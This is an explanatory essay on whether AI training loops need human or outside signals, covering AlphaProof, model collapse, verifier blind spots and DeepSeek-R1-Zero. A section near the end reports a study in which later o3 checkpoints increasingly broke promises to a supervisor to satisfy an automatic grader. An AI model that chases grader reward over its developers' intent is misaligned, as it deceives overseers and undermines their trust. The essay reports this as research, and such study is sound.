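|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, with no self-play | 936 |
| Imitation, then self-play | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for drifting from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, plus strategies from human replays | 1,540 |

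Without human data, AlphaStar played worse than the game's "Very Easy" computer opponent, which was rated 418. Self-play that started from imitation added 84 points to the rating from imitation alone, and continuing to use the human data during self-play added another 520. This is strong evidence that imitation does more than get learning started, at least for the methods of 2019 and the limited training in this experiment.

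Still, the replays count as a one-time input. The team collected them once, and although AlphaStar used them in every round, nobody had to play new games for it during training. StarCraft also shared Go's other great advantage, since the rules determine who wins.

### Text and ratings for language models

Language models lack that advantage too, because no program contains the rules of English or the facts of history in the way that a chess program contains the rules of chess. A language model cannot learn them by playing against itself, so it learns them by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, most of which people produced. Meta trained the first version of its Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the third on 15 trillion, as Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues note in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). By then, other models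 had written some of the text on the web.

A model that predicts text well doesn't necessarily give useful answers, and no rule determines which of two emails is better. Developers therefore turned to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of answers. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. This meant people had to supply the verifier, which in Go had come from the rules of the game.

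The second model can grade millions of answers from a much smaller number of human comparisons. But as the language model improves, it writes answers unlike the ones people compared, and the grades become less reliable. Developers then often collect new comparisons, so these are more of a recurring input than AlphaStar's replays were. Yang and colleagues add that expert ratings are expensive and experts are few, and that once a model is about as good as the people who rate it, their ratings may contain too little information to improve it further.

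### AlphaProof needed problems

Mathematics has a verifier as dependable as the rules of Go. The checker for Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, accepts a proof only if every step is valid. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which adapts AlphaZero's method, treats proving as a game for one player. The position is what the program still has to prove, and a move is a step written in Lean. The program loses a point for each move, which favors short proofs. AlphaProof's network estimates how many moves remain, rather than the result of the game as AlphaZero's does.

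Mathematics has no starting position like the empty board in Go, from which self-play can reach every other position. AlphaProof needs a statement to prove, and it needs a great many different ones to learn mathematics broadly. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a version of Google's Gemini model translated about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements, usually several for each problem. Even wrong translations were useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them.

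The translator also needed human work. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand to give it examples. A small loop then extended these to about 70,000, partly by having a weaker version of AlphaProof check whether a new translation was equivalent to one already known to be correct. The translation work used about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 used for AlphaProof's main training.

AlphaProof learned partly from human proofs, according to the paper published in November 2025, more than a year after the system's debut. It first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 individual steps from human proofs in Mathlib, a public library of mathematics in Lean. Those human steps also made up 10 percent of every batch in the main training, with AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs making up the rest. This contradicts Hoogland, who counted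 AlphaProof as the self-taught successor in theorem proving and understood it to involve no imitation once the translations were ready. The human steps put AlphaProof closer to AlphaStar than to AlphaGo Zero, although their presence alone doesn't show whether they were necessary.

AlphaProof's public test was the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. It solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that the two programs together scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Experts translated the contest problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof took two to three days for each of its solutions, while contestants have nine hours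 for all six problems.

During those days, AlphaProof ran its training loop again for each problem, practicing on hundreds of thousands of variations that Gemini wrote, some simpler and some more general. A model was already supplying most of the problems, though each set was based on one that a person had written. Two contest problems, both in combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging), remained unsolved. Combinatorics was also the translator's weakest subject in a test on older Olympiad problems. It translated 33 percent of them correctly, compared with 81 percent in algebra, so AlphaProof may have had fewer good combinatorics problems to learn from. The subject may also be harder for it.

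### Models that reviewed their own answers

While these systems still took in human material, other researchers tried to improve language models with no outside help. The simplest idea was to ask a model to find its own mistakes. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds. GPT-4's accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 95.5 percent to 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice common-sense test fell from 75.8 to 41.8 percent.

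Earlier studies had found large improvements from the same procedure, but they had used the correct answers to decide when to stop. When Huang and colleagues did this too, GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7 percent on the common-sense test. Accuracy can't fall in that setup because the model stops revising once its answer is right. The test has five options per question, so a model that started at 75.8 percent and then guessed twice at random among the remaining options would reach about 88 percent. Most of the improvement could therefore have come from the answer key rather than the reviewing.

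Huang and colleagues conclude that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct. On the math problems, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, but when it changed one, it more often turned a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse.

Majority voting did work without outside help. When GPT-3.5 answered each math problem nine times and the most common answer was used, accuracy rose from 76.7 to 88.2 percent. A debate among three copies of the model reached only 83.0 percent with the same number of answers. So even in 2023, a model's answers together contained usable information about which one was right, although the model could not extract it by reviewing a single answer. The experiments changed only the prompts, not the models' weights, so they did not test what a model could learn to do with training.

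### Models that trained on their own text

Training on a model's own output brings a separate danger, which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called model collapse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, they studied a chain of models, each trained on text the previous one wrote. They found that the models gradually lose information about the original data, starting with whatever is rare.

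The basic cause is sampling. Suppose a fact appears in a share $q$ of a model's outputs, and the next model trains on $M$ of them. The chance that the fact is missing from the new training set is

$$(1-q)^M.$$

A fact that appears once in a thousand outputs has about a 37 percent chance of being missing from a training set of a thousand. If it is missing, even a model that copies its training data perfectly will never produce it, and neither will any model after it. The remaining facts face the same risk in every generation. Because lost facts never return, the chain in this idealized case ends with a model that always produces the same thing. Real models also make errors, which later generations learn as if they were facts.

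Shumailov and colleagues tested this with a small language model from Meta and a collection of Wikipedia articles. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued with a somewhat confused passage about church architecture. The ninth generation after it produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When the team kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each generation's training, performance got only slightly worse.

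Gerstgrasser and colleagues, responding to an earlier version of this work, argued that the usual experiment was unrealistic because each generation's data replaced everything before it, whereas in practice new text is added to the old. They trained chains of small language models on simple children's stories. The error on new stories rose from generation to generation when each model's stories replaced the existing collection, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it.

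They also proved a version of the result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each round replaces the data, it adds about the same amount of squared error as the round before, so after $n$ rounds the error is $n$ times what it was after the first. If the data accumulate, the newest batch in round $i$ is only $1/i$ of the whole. Its noise moves the fit by about $1/i$ as much, which adds only $1/i^2$ as much squared error:

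$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} < \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64.$$

After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the first round's if new data replaces the old, and at most about 1.6 times if the data accumulates. The larger amount of data explains only part of the difference. If each round trains on a collection as large as the accumulated one but written entirely by the latest model, the error grows like $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots$, which reaches about 5 after 100 rounds and has no upper limit.

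This result counters the claim that collapse is inevitable, but it shows only that the decline has a limit, not that models improve. Image models in the same study still declined slowly when data accumulated, and they stopped generating details such as glasses on faces. The result is also little evidence about whether people are needed, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original children's stories. A fixed body of data from outside the chain of models protected it.

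Neither team filtered the models' outputs before training on them, a large difference from the loops that worked. AlphaProof also trained mostly on its own output, but only on proofs and disproofs that Lean had accepted. AlphaGo Zero trained on its own games, and the rules determined the result of each one. Model collapse is a problem for loops without selection, but the experiments don't show that it would affect a loop with good selection.

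### Why the AlphaGo trend doesn't carry over

Go made self-play easy in ways that became clear only when researchers tried other tasks. Even random games of Go end with a winner, so an untrained program can learn from them. StarCraft also has a winner, but random play almost never finds a good strategy. Ordinary language has no rule for deciding who wins, and mathematics has no single starting position. People filled these gaps with replays for StarCraft, ratings for language and problems for mathematics.

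The AlphaGo series therefore shows how quickly better methods removed human inputs while the kind of task stayed nearly the same. But AI developers move to wider tasks as their methods improve, so the amount of human input at any time depends on whether methods are improving faster than tasks are widening. Someone in 2018 who extended the trend from 30 million human positions to none would have wrongly expected AlphaStar to need no human replays.

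The human inputs that came back may not be permanent. Developers use human data when they have it and it helps, even if they could manage without it. Of these cases, only AlphaStar was tested directly without human data, and that test used 2019 methods. Human games had also looked necessary for Go until AlphaGo Zero learned without them. By 2025, some language models were training without problems written by people.

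AlphaProof's library of human proofs was a one-time input, like AlphaStar's replays. Of the human inputs that returned in these years, ratings had the most potential to make a loop's speed depend on how many people were available, because a model needs new ratings as it changes.

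## Whether a closed loop needs an outside signal: the arguments of 2024 to 2026

A model that needs new ratings as it changes could rate its own answers, which would save the raters' time. This loop would run without people, and if the model also wrote its own problems, it would need nothing from outside. Many researchers doubt that this can go on for long, and some argue that no future method could make it work. Experiments can't support a claim that strong, because a failed experiment counts only against the method it tested. A valid proof would apply to every method that meets its assumptions.

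### A limit on what processing can add

Suppose a friend looks at a tossed coin and reports the result, but is wrong one time in ten. A listener can write the report down, translate it or think about it for a year, and will still name the right side at most 90 percent of the time. The general form of this rule is the data processing inequality. It uses mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, which is the number of bits by which learning $Y$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$. The friend's report provides about 0.53 of the coin's one bit. If $Z$ comes from processing $Y$, with no other access to $X$, then

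$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, apply this to models that train on their own output. Let $X$ be the ability that the developers want, and $P_t$ the model's weights after round $t$. In each round the model writes some data, and training on that data turns $P_t$ into $P_{t+1}$. If neither the writing nor the training uses any information about $X$ beyond what is in $P_t$, then

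$$I(P_{t+1};X) \le I(P_t;X).$$

The model never has more information about $X$ than it had at the start, however long the loop runs. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and adds that real loops will usually lose information, because samples are finite and models have limited capacity.

The theorem is correct, but it depends on an assumption that, as Wang and colleagues note, fails when the loop receives outside data or a check against the true answers. The theorem also gives an upper limit, not a prediction of how a loop will perform. A model that has read much of the internet may contain far more information about mathematics than it can use when answering a question, and the inequality doesn't limit how much of that information a loop can turn into ability. In the loop that Wang and colleagues tested, accuracy rose until the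 fourth round and then declined.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) argue in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that a model trained only to imitate its predecessor's text can at best become an exact copy of that predecessor. Copying errors will make it different, but nothing makes those errors useful. A loop of pure imitation therefore has no direction in which to improve. Anything that provides a direction, such as a rule for keeping some outputs and discarding others, is a further part of the loop that needs its own explanation.

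### How AlphaZero learned from its own games

AlphaZero is the obvious problem for the information argument. It was given only random weights and the rules of chess, and it became stronger than any human player. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, treat this as a puzzle for information theory. The rules and the learning algorithm both have short descriptions, and by the usual measures the trained network contains almost no information beyond them. Yet the descriptions alone don't help anyone choose a move.

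Part of the answer is that the inequality hardly applies to chess. The rules determine the best move in every position, so in the information-theoretic sense there is no uncertainty about it. The mutual information between the network and perfect play is therefore zero both before and after training. The inequality then requires only that zero be no greater than zero, which holds however much the network improves. Mutual information counts everything that follows from the rules as already known, no matter how much calculation is needed to work it out.

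An example from Zenil and colleagues shows what changes when calculation takes time. A learner owns eight boxes, one of which holds a prize, so formally it has all three bits of information about where the prize is. If it can open only four boxes, it has a 50% chance of finding the prize, which gives three bits. Otherwise it learns that the prize is in one of the other four, which gives one bit, so the average is two. With more time, the average gets closer to three, although the contents of the boxes never change. Zenil and his coauthors are skeptical about self-improving language models, but they too conclude that the inequality can't show which methods will succeed, since it sets the same limit for every method.

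Finzi and colleagues turn this idea into a measure. They consider every program $P$ that can predict some data $X$ within a time limit $T$, and pick the one that minimizes

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{1}{P(X)}\right].$$

The first term is the length of the program in bits, and the second is the number of bits needed to record what the program fails to predict. For the program that minimizes the sum, the first term is the data's epiplexity, which measures the structure that a learner with limited time can extract. The second term is the randomness that remains for such a learner. A page of repeated letters has little of either. A page of random letters has a lot of randomness but almost no epiplexity, because no long program predicts it better than a short one.

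By this measure, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random key into a long string of digits. The string contains no more information than the key by Shannon's standard measure. But Finzi and colleagues prove that, for anyone with realistic computing time and no key, the string is almost as unpredictable as the same number of coin tosses.

That kind of information is useless to a learner, so they also looked for computation that creates structure. They used cellular automata, which are rows of on-or-off cells that all update in steps, following a fixed rule based on each cell and its two neighbors. The team ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Rule 15 produced a simple repeating pattern, which the model learned quickly and completely. Rule 30 produced a result so irregular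 that the model made no progress. Rule 54 produced a mixture of order and disorder, and the model kept improving as it got more computing power. The three rules are about equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, but only rule 54 produced much that was worth learning.

They also found that a learner can need more structure than the process that produced its data. In an example they take from Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, a reader who can predict the murderer's name in a detective story has had to work it out from the clues, while the author may have picked the murderer first. In their experiment, they hid some of the starting cells of a rule 30 automaton, and the model had to work out the hidden cells from the result. The more cells they hid, the more structure the model learned, although the computing it needed grew exponentially. A closed loop could create its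 own exercises in the same way. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy but recovering them from the product is hard, so a program can set itself problems that it can't yet solve and still know the answers.

This reply to the information argument has limits. Epiplexity measures how much structure data contains, not whether that structure helps with a particular task, so a loop could learn a lot that is useless. Computation also reveals only what follows from the information already in the loop. A model can work out the value of a bishop from the rules of chess, but nothing in its weights determines who will win next year's election. The inequality applies in full to facts like that, so a closed loop can't learn them with more computation. In practice, many results in chemistry and biology also have to come from experiments, because calculating them from known laws would take too long.

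AlphaZero needed outside input only once, when people fixed the rules before the first game. The program that applied the rules never added anything new, so the training was closed in the strict sense of the term, and AlphaZero improved for as long as DeepMind ran it. Zenil and colleagues disagree that the loop was closed, because the rules were outside the network and the network could not change them.

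### Judging answers better than producing them

Outside games and formal proofs, a loop without outside help usually has to use the model's own judgment. This can work if the model is better at recognizing good answers than at writing them, as many people are with music. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, named the difference the generation-verification gap. Let $J(f)$ be the average true score of the answers that model $f$ writes, and let $f_g$ stand for the same answers after a verifier $g$ has filtered them. The gap is

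$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f).$$

If the model then learns to write answers like the ones that passed, its score rises by about the size of the gap, minus whatever the training fails to transfer. When $f$ and $g$ are the same model, the model has improved itself. This doesn't conflict with the data processing inequality, because the knowledge the model used to recognize good answers was already in its weights, and training made that knowledge available for writing answers too.

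To measure the gap, Song and colleagues had each model write 128 answers to every question and then judge them. The smallest models had no gap on grade-school math, so filtering their answers didn't help. Among larger models given a suitable judging prompt, the gap grew with the computing power used in their original training, when the team measured it as a share of the remaining room for improvement.

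The gap also depended on the task. On trivia questions it was below one percentage point for every model, even though the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41 percent of them correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact generally can't recognize it either. On four-by-four sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 model from 9 percent correct to 26 percent. The three smaller ones gained essentially nothing, although checking a finished sudoku is much easier than solving one. Song and colleagues suggest that even an easy check takes some reasoning, which the smaller models lacked. If so, filtering helps only when the model can do the checking, however much easier that is than doing the task.

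When the team repeated the loop, the gap shrank to almost nothing within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. One of the smaller models became more likely to answer correctly on the first try, but less likely to find the right answer when it had many tries at a question. Song and colleagues think it may have failed to recognize rare correct answers and settled on wrong ones.

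Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the same process with two equations. $U_s$ measures how uncertain the model is about the answers it writes directly, and $U_v$ how uncertain it is about the ones it picks as best from several attempts. Lower is better for both, and the gap between them is $G = U_s - U_v$. They assume that this gap drives all the learning:

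$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E \approx kG - b.$$

Here $\alpha$ is how fast the solver learns from a given gap, and $\beta$ is how fast the verifier does. The constants $k$ and $b$ come from fitting a straight line to the data. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the solver catches up with the verifier, and learning slows as the gap closes until both level off. The curves fit the results of the paper's experiments with several models on math questions well.

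The interesting part is how far the solver gets before it stops. In the simplest case, with $b = 0$ and a starting gap of $G_0$, its total improvement is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\alpha - \beta}\,G_0.$$

If the verifier doesn't learn at all, the solver gains the starting gap. If the verifier learns half as fast as the solver, the solver gains twice the starting gap, and if it learns 90 percent as fast, ten times. As $\beta$ approaches $\alpha$, the gain grows without limit. Sun and colleagues' model levels off because they assume the solver learns faster than the verifier, so it doesn't show that every loop must level off. The model's good fit suggests the assumption was right for the loops they ran. It would fail if a model could learn to judge as quickly as it learns to answer, and the mathematics doesn't rule that out.

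But their measure of ability is based on the probability that the model assigns to its own answers, so a model that grows more confident in a wrong answer counts as having improved.

### Errors that the verifier accepts every time

Confident errors matter because a loop can multiply them. Suppose 30 percent of a model's answers are correct, and its verifier accepts 80 percent of the correct answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones. The accepted answers become the training data, and the next version of the model gives answers in the same proportions as that data. If $p$ is the share of correct answers, then after one round it is

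$$p' = \frac{0.8\,p}{0.8\,p + 0.3\,(1-p)}.$$

Starting from 30 percent, this gives 53 percent, then 75, then 89. The verifier makes many mistakes, but they are random, so a wrong answer that passes one round will probably fail a later one.

Now suppose that some mistakes are not random. A tenth of the original answers are wrong in a way that the verifier never detects, perhaps because they rest on an error that is also built into the verifier, and it accepts all of them. It accepts only 18.3 percent of the other wrong answers, so its overall acceptance rate for wrong answers is still 30 percent at the start.

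| Round | Correct answers if the verifier errs at random | Correct answers if it always accepts one kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 53% | 53% |
| 2 | 75% | 62% |
| 3 | 89% | 60% |
| 4 | 96% | 55% |

The two verifiers have the same error rates when tested before the first round, and they produce the same result in that round, but their results differ afterward. Each round multiplies the amount of every kind of answer by the rate at which the verifier accepts it, so the kind with the highest rate eventually makes up almost all of the answers. The verifier accepts 80% of correct answers but every error of the kind it can't detect. By the ninth round the model is less accurate than when it started, and its accuracy keeps falling toward zero. In the long run, the outcome depends much more on the kind of error the verifier accepts most often than on its average accuracy.

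The same arithmetic shows that a little outside help would be enough. Suppose a separate check, such as running some of the answers as code, catches half of the unnoticed errors in each round and rejects nothing that is correct. Accuracy then goes from 30 percent to 60, 81, 90 and 95. Any check that catches more than a fifth of those errors in every round pushes their rate below 0.8, and the correct answers eventually prevail. But the check has to continue, because any errors left when it stops will start to spread again.

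The example is simpler than reality, since a real verifier changes as the model does and may lose old blind spots or acquire new ones. Still, there is evidence that a model has some of the same blind spots when it checks its work as when it produces it. A survey by Chen and colleagues cites a study by Tan and colleagues in which a model was trained with rewards that depended on its own confidence. The training over-rewarded the mistakes the model was most confident about. The survey also describes the Mirror Loop experiment, in which models from three companies reviewed and rewrote their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each rewrite fell by 55 percent, so the models were increasingly rephrasing themselves. A single outside check in the third round got them to add more new information again.

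Chen and colleagues rank verifiers by reliability. Proof checkers come first because they never accept an invalid proof. Tests and other ways of running a program come next because they are reliable about what they cover but don't cover everything. Models trained to act as judges rank below those, and a model's confidence in its own answers ranks last. Across the papers surveyed, loops improved more when their verifiers ranked higher, although the survey presents this as an impression from reading the papers and not as a measured law. It concludes that loops with no outside grounding degrade, that no practical system has to run without it, and that nobody has established how little is enough.

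This makes the verification argument rather weak for mathematics. A proof checker has no blind spot of the kind in the table, assuming its code is correct. It is also a fixed program that people write once, and it can be part of the loop from the start, like the rules of chess. The argument is much stronger for essays, business plans or research ideas, where no fixed program can detect the errors that a model and its verifier share.

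### Schaul's observer

A proof checker can verify proofs, but it can't determine which theorems are worth proving. Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind sets out this "problem of the standard" clearly in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024). He imagines an agent that learns inside a closed system, with nothing going in or out. An observer outside the system measures the agent's performance, and the system counts as improving if that performance keeps rising.

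Because the system is closed, the agent never receives the observer's measurements. It has to learn from a proxy, a score inside the system that stands in for what the observer cares about. Schaul argues that the agent can master any ability if three conditions hold. The proxy's feedback must contain enough information and stay in line with the observer's measure. The agent's experience must remain broad enough to cover everything the observer cares about, since even a perfect proxy gives no feedback on behavior the agent never tries. And the agent needs enough computing power and memory, which Schaul treats as a temporary problem.

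His example is a system that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The system contains an agent that reads and writes mathematics, the proof checker Lean, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and an initially empty list of lemmas, or intermediate results. The agent earns one point for each new proof of a statement in the collection. It can also propose lemmas and add them to the list. Over time it learns to break theorems into smaller steps and to find reusable lemmas. Eventually it proves the Riemann hypothesis, and the observer stops the system.

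In Schaul's example, people supply the checker, the collection of statements, the scoring rule and the choice of the Riemann hypothesis as the goal, all before the loop starts. He also admits that mathematics avoids most of the difficulty with feedback. For language in general, he thinks no current training method has feedback good enough for a closed system. Predicting the next word rewards something other than usefulness. Human preferences reflect what the observer wants, but they come from outside the system. A model trained to predict those preferences can be placed inside it, but the agent can learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

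Schaul suggests replacing the single judge of everything with many "language games", such as debates or negotiations, each with its own rules and a score that works for that game. The remaining task is to choose which games are worth playing, which is easier than grading every sentence and can be done after seeing what the agent learned from them. But that choice also requires a standard, and Schaul leaves open whether any automatic measure could make it well for long.

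*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), by Edward Hughes and colleagues, including Schaul, gives a well-known definition of open-endedness that also involves an observer. A system is open-ended if its products are both novel and learnable to that observer. Novel means that an observer who has seen the products up to some point gets worse and worse at predicting later ones. Learnable means that seeing more of the earlier products improves the predictions. This excludes a clock, which isn't novel, and television static, which isn't learnable. The definition depends on the observer, so a chess program that keeps surprising a beginner may be quite predictable to a stronger program.

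These definitions do not imply that improvement always needs someone to judge it. Schaul's observer has no effect on the agent, which would go on learning if the observer left halfway through. The loop needs only the proxy, which somebody can set up once, though people need an observer's measure to call the process an improvement. The observer in Hughes's definition only has to make predictions, which a program can do.

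Natural selection is an even clearer example of complex abilities developing without a human judge. It produced eyes, wings and eventually human brains because organisms that left more offspring passed on more of their genes. Nobody set these as goals or inspected the results. This doesn't show that such abilities can develop in a closed loop, because survival and reproduction always depended on the physical world, where climate, food and predators kept changing.

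Natural selection also didn't improve organisms by any standard people would recognize. Fish that settled in dark caves lost their eyes, which were of no use there. A developer who started a similar process among AI systems would get whatever survived and spread, which might not be what anyone wanted. Natural selection therefore counts against the claim that a loop needs people to produce something capable, but the example doesn't help a developer who wants the loop to produce something in particular.

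### When a proxy stops serving its purpose

A developer with a specific goal can try to encode it once, as a scoring rule or a trained judge, and let the loop run. But the score can later stop matching the goal in two ways.

One problem with a closed loop is that the judge changes. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* describes a model being trained as a judge, which had to infer the grading criteria from a conversation and had no correct criteria to compare them with. Its judgments got worse over time even though the answers it was judging stayed the same, so its criteria must have shifted. Developers can prevent this by freezing the judge, as Lenat did when he prevented EURISKO from modifying part of its own code.

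The model may also learn to aim for high scores from the judge, and freezing the judge doesn't prevent this. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run, before any safety training. An automatic grader scored the model's outputs during that run.

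A model trying to get a good grade and a model trying to do what its developers intend will behave the same whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the team changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The team then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

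| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The later version also usually broke the promise before it had read any of the documents, so it seems to have acted by default as though the grader cared mainly about finished tasks. It often stated the conflict explicitly in its written reasoning.

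The team found a similar trend in 14 coding tests about harmless preferences, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. On average, when the grader disagreed with users or developers, later versions followed the grader more often than earlier ones did. When two parties other than the grader disagreed, the models' choices changed comparatively little during training. That makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

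This is good evidence that more training against a fixed grader can make a model focus more on the grader, but it comes from one training run of one model, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. These versions also hadn't had the safety training that OpenAI gives its released models. Højmark and colleagues doubt that such training would reliably solve the problem, because a model that correctly predicts what the safety graders reward will also score well with them.

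The o3 run was open to an outside signal, since the grader gave the model feedback throughout, but the model still moved away from what the developers wanted. A steady supply of the same signal therefore doesn't prevent this drift. New information about the purpose itself would help, if it came from a source that the model hasn't learned to satisfy. The problem arises only where the score is an imperfect stand-in for something else. Games like Go don't need the new information, because a program that only pursues wins is exactly what the developers asked for.

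A standard can also fail even if the score remains accurate. In what Chen and colleagues call frame lock-in, a loop has a reliable verifier and varied data, and makes steady progress on a question that is no longer worth answering. They cite an experiment in which AI agents received records of earlier failed attempts. The records sped up the agents' work but could also keep a capable agent from trying anything outside the earlier approach. Chen and colleagues argue that noticing frame lock-in takes a point of view outside the loop's criteria. They don't show that this point of view has to be human, and research fields run by people also get stuck on stale questions.

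### Some signal, a continuing signal and a human signal

People who say a loop needs an outside signal may mean that it needs one at some point, that it needs one for as long as it runs, or that the signal has to come from humans. The arguments support these three claims to very different degrees.

| Argument | Some outside signal | A continuing outside signal | A human signal |
|---|---|---|---|
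| Processing can't add information | Yes, for anything the loop can't work out from what it has | Only for facts that are new or keep changing | No |
| Verifiers have blind spots | Yes, though a proof checker or a set of rules supplied at the start can be enough | Yes, where the model and its verifier share errors | No |
| Someone has to set the standard | Yes, if the loop is to produce something in particular | Where the score can come apart from the purpose | Only where the purpose is to satisfy people |

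Hardly anyone disputes the claim in the first column. Even AlphaZero needed the rules of chess. Most of the disagreement is about the claim in the second column, where how much is needed matters as much as whether any is needed.

Zenil and colleagues work out an example of how small a continuing signal can be. In each round $t$, a share $\alpha_t$ of the model's training data comes from a fixed outside source, and the rest comes from the model itself. (This $\alpha_t$ has nothing to do with the learning speed in the equations of Sun and colleagues.) The share of the model's original error that remains after $t$ rounds is

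$$(1-\alpha_0)(1-\alpha_1)\cdots(1-\alpha_{t-1}).$$

If the outside shares are $\frac12, \frac13, \frac14$ and so on, the error remaining after $t$ rounds is $\frac{1}{t+1}$ of the original, so it falls to 1 percent after 99 rounds and keeps falling toward zero. If the shares are $\frac14, \frac19, \frac1{16}$ and so on, the error never drops below half of the original. Both series of shares shrink toward zero, but only the first has an infinite sum. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier claim by Zenil that loops must degenerate if the outside share vanishes, and they call it too strong.

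The number of outside samples can grow, however, even as their share of the data shrinks toward zero. The formula assumes unlimited samples. Finite samples also introduce chance errors, which Zenil and colleagues show can be overcome if the number of outside samples per round keeps growing. In their example, the hundredth round uses 10,000 samples, of which 100 come from outside. That is only 1 percent, but it is fifty times as many outside samples as in the first round. They show that this many is enough, but not that a loop needs so many. The growth hardly matters if the samples come from an instrument or a test program, but if each one takes a person ten minutes, the human time per round goes up even while the human share of the data goes down.

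Sun and colleagues found that when they gave a model limited help from a different verifier, the final result was about the same whether the help came early, late or in between. This suggests that a fixed amount of outside judgment need not be spread over the whole run, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to supply it only once. But their experiments were short, and they didn't test for the kind of slow drift that Højmark and colleagues found.

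The claim that the signal must be human has the least support. Despite their skepticism, Zenil and colleagues accept that a robot scientist could work with hardly any human help and still be corrected by evidence from the world. They worry about a loop in which the model supplies the proposals, the evidence and the judgment. Adding a person who only repeated the model's opinions would not fix this.

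People are hard to replace where the purpose of the system is to do what they want. Researchers can't calculate what a patient would accept as a fair trade between a longer life and a more comfortable one, or learn it from an experiment that doesn't involve the patient. Such preferences also change, so a record of them goes out of date. But this signal can come from what the millions of people who use a system ask for, correct and reject, so it doesn't have to take up researchers' time.

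## Language models that write their own problems, 2025 and 2026

In 2025, several research groups built loops close to the ones these arguments describe. They removed human inputs in stages, starting with the worked solutions, then the problems, and finally the program that checks the answers. Some called this training from "zero data", meaning no human data after pretraining, since every loop started from a pretrained language model.

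### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: human problems without human solutions

Developers had usually taught models to reason by having them imitate worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained without this step. The company gave the model problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and rewarded it for each correct final answer. The model could reason in any way before answering.

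For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers. A program compared them with the known answer or, for coding problems, ran them on test cases. Leaving aside a separate reward for the right format, a correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. Training then compared each reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets $A = 1.73$, which makes it more likely, and each wrong one gets $-0.58$, which makes it less likely. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing about correctness from that problem, so a problem is useful only if the model solves it sometimes but not always.

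On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers got longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so.

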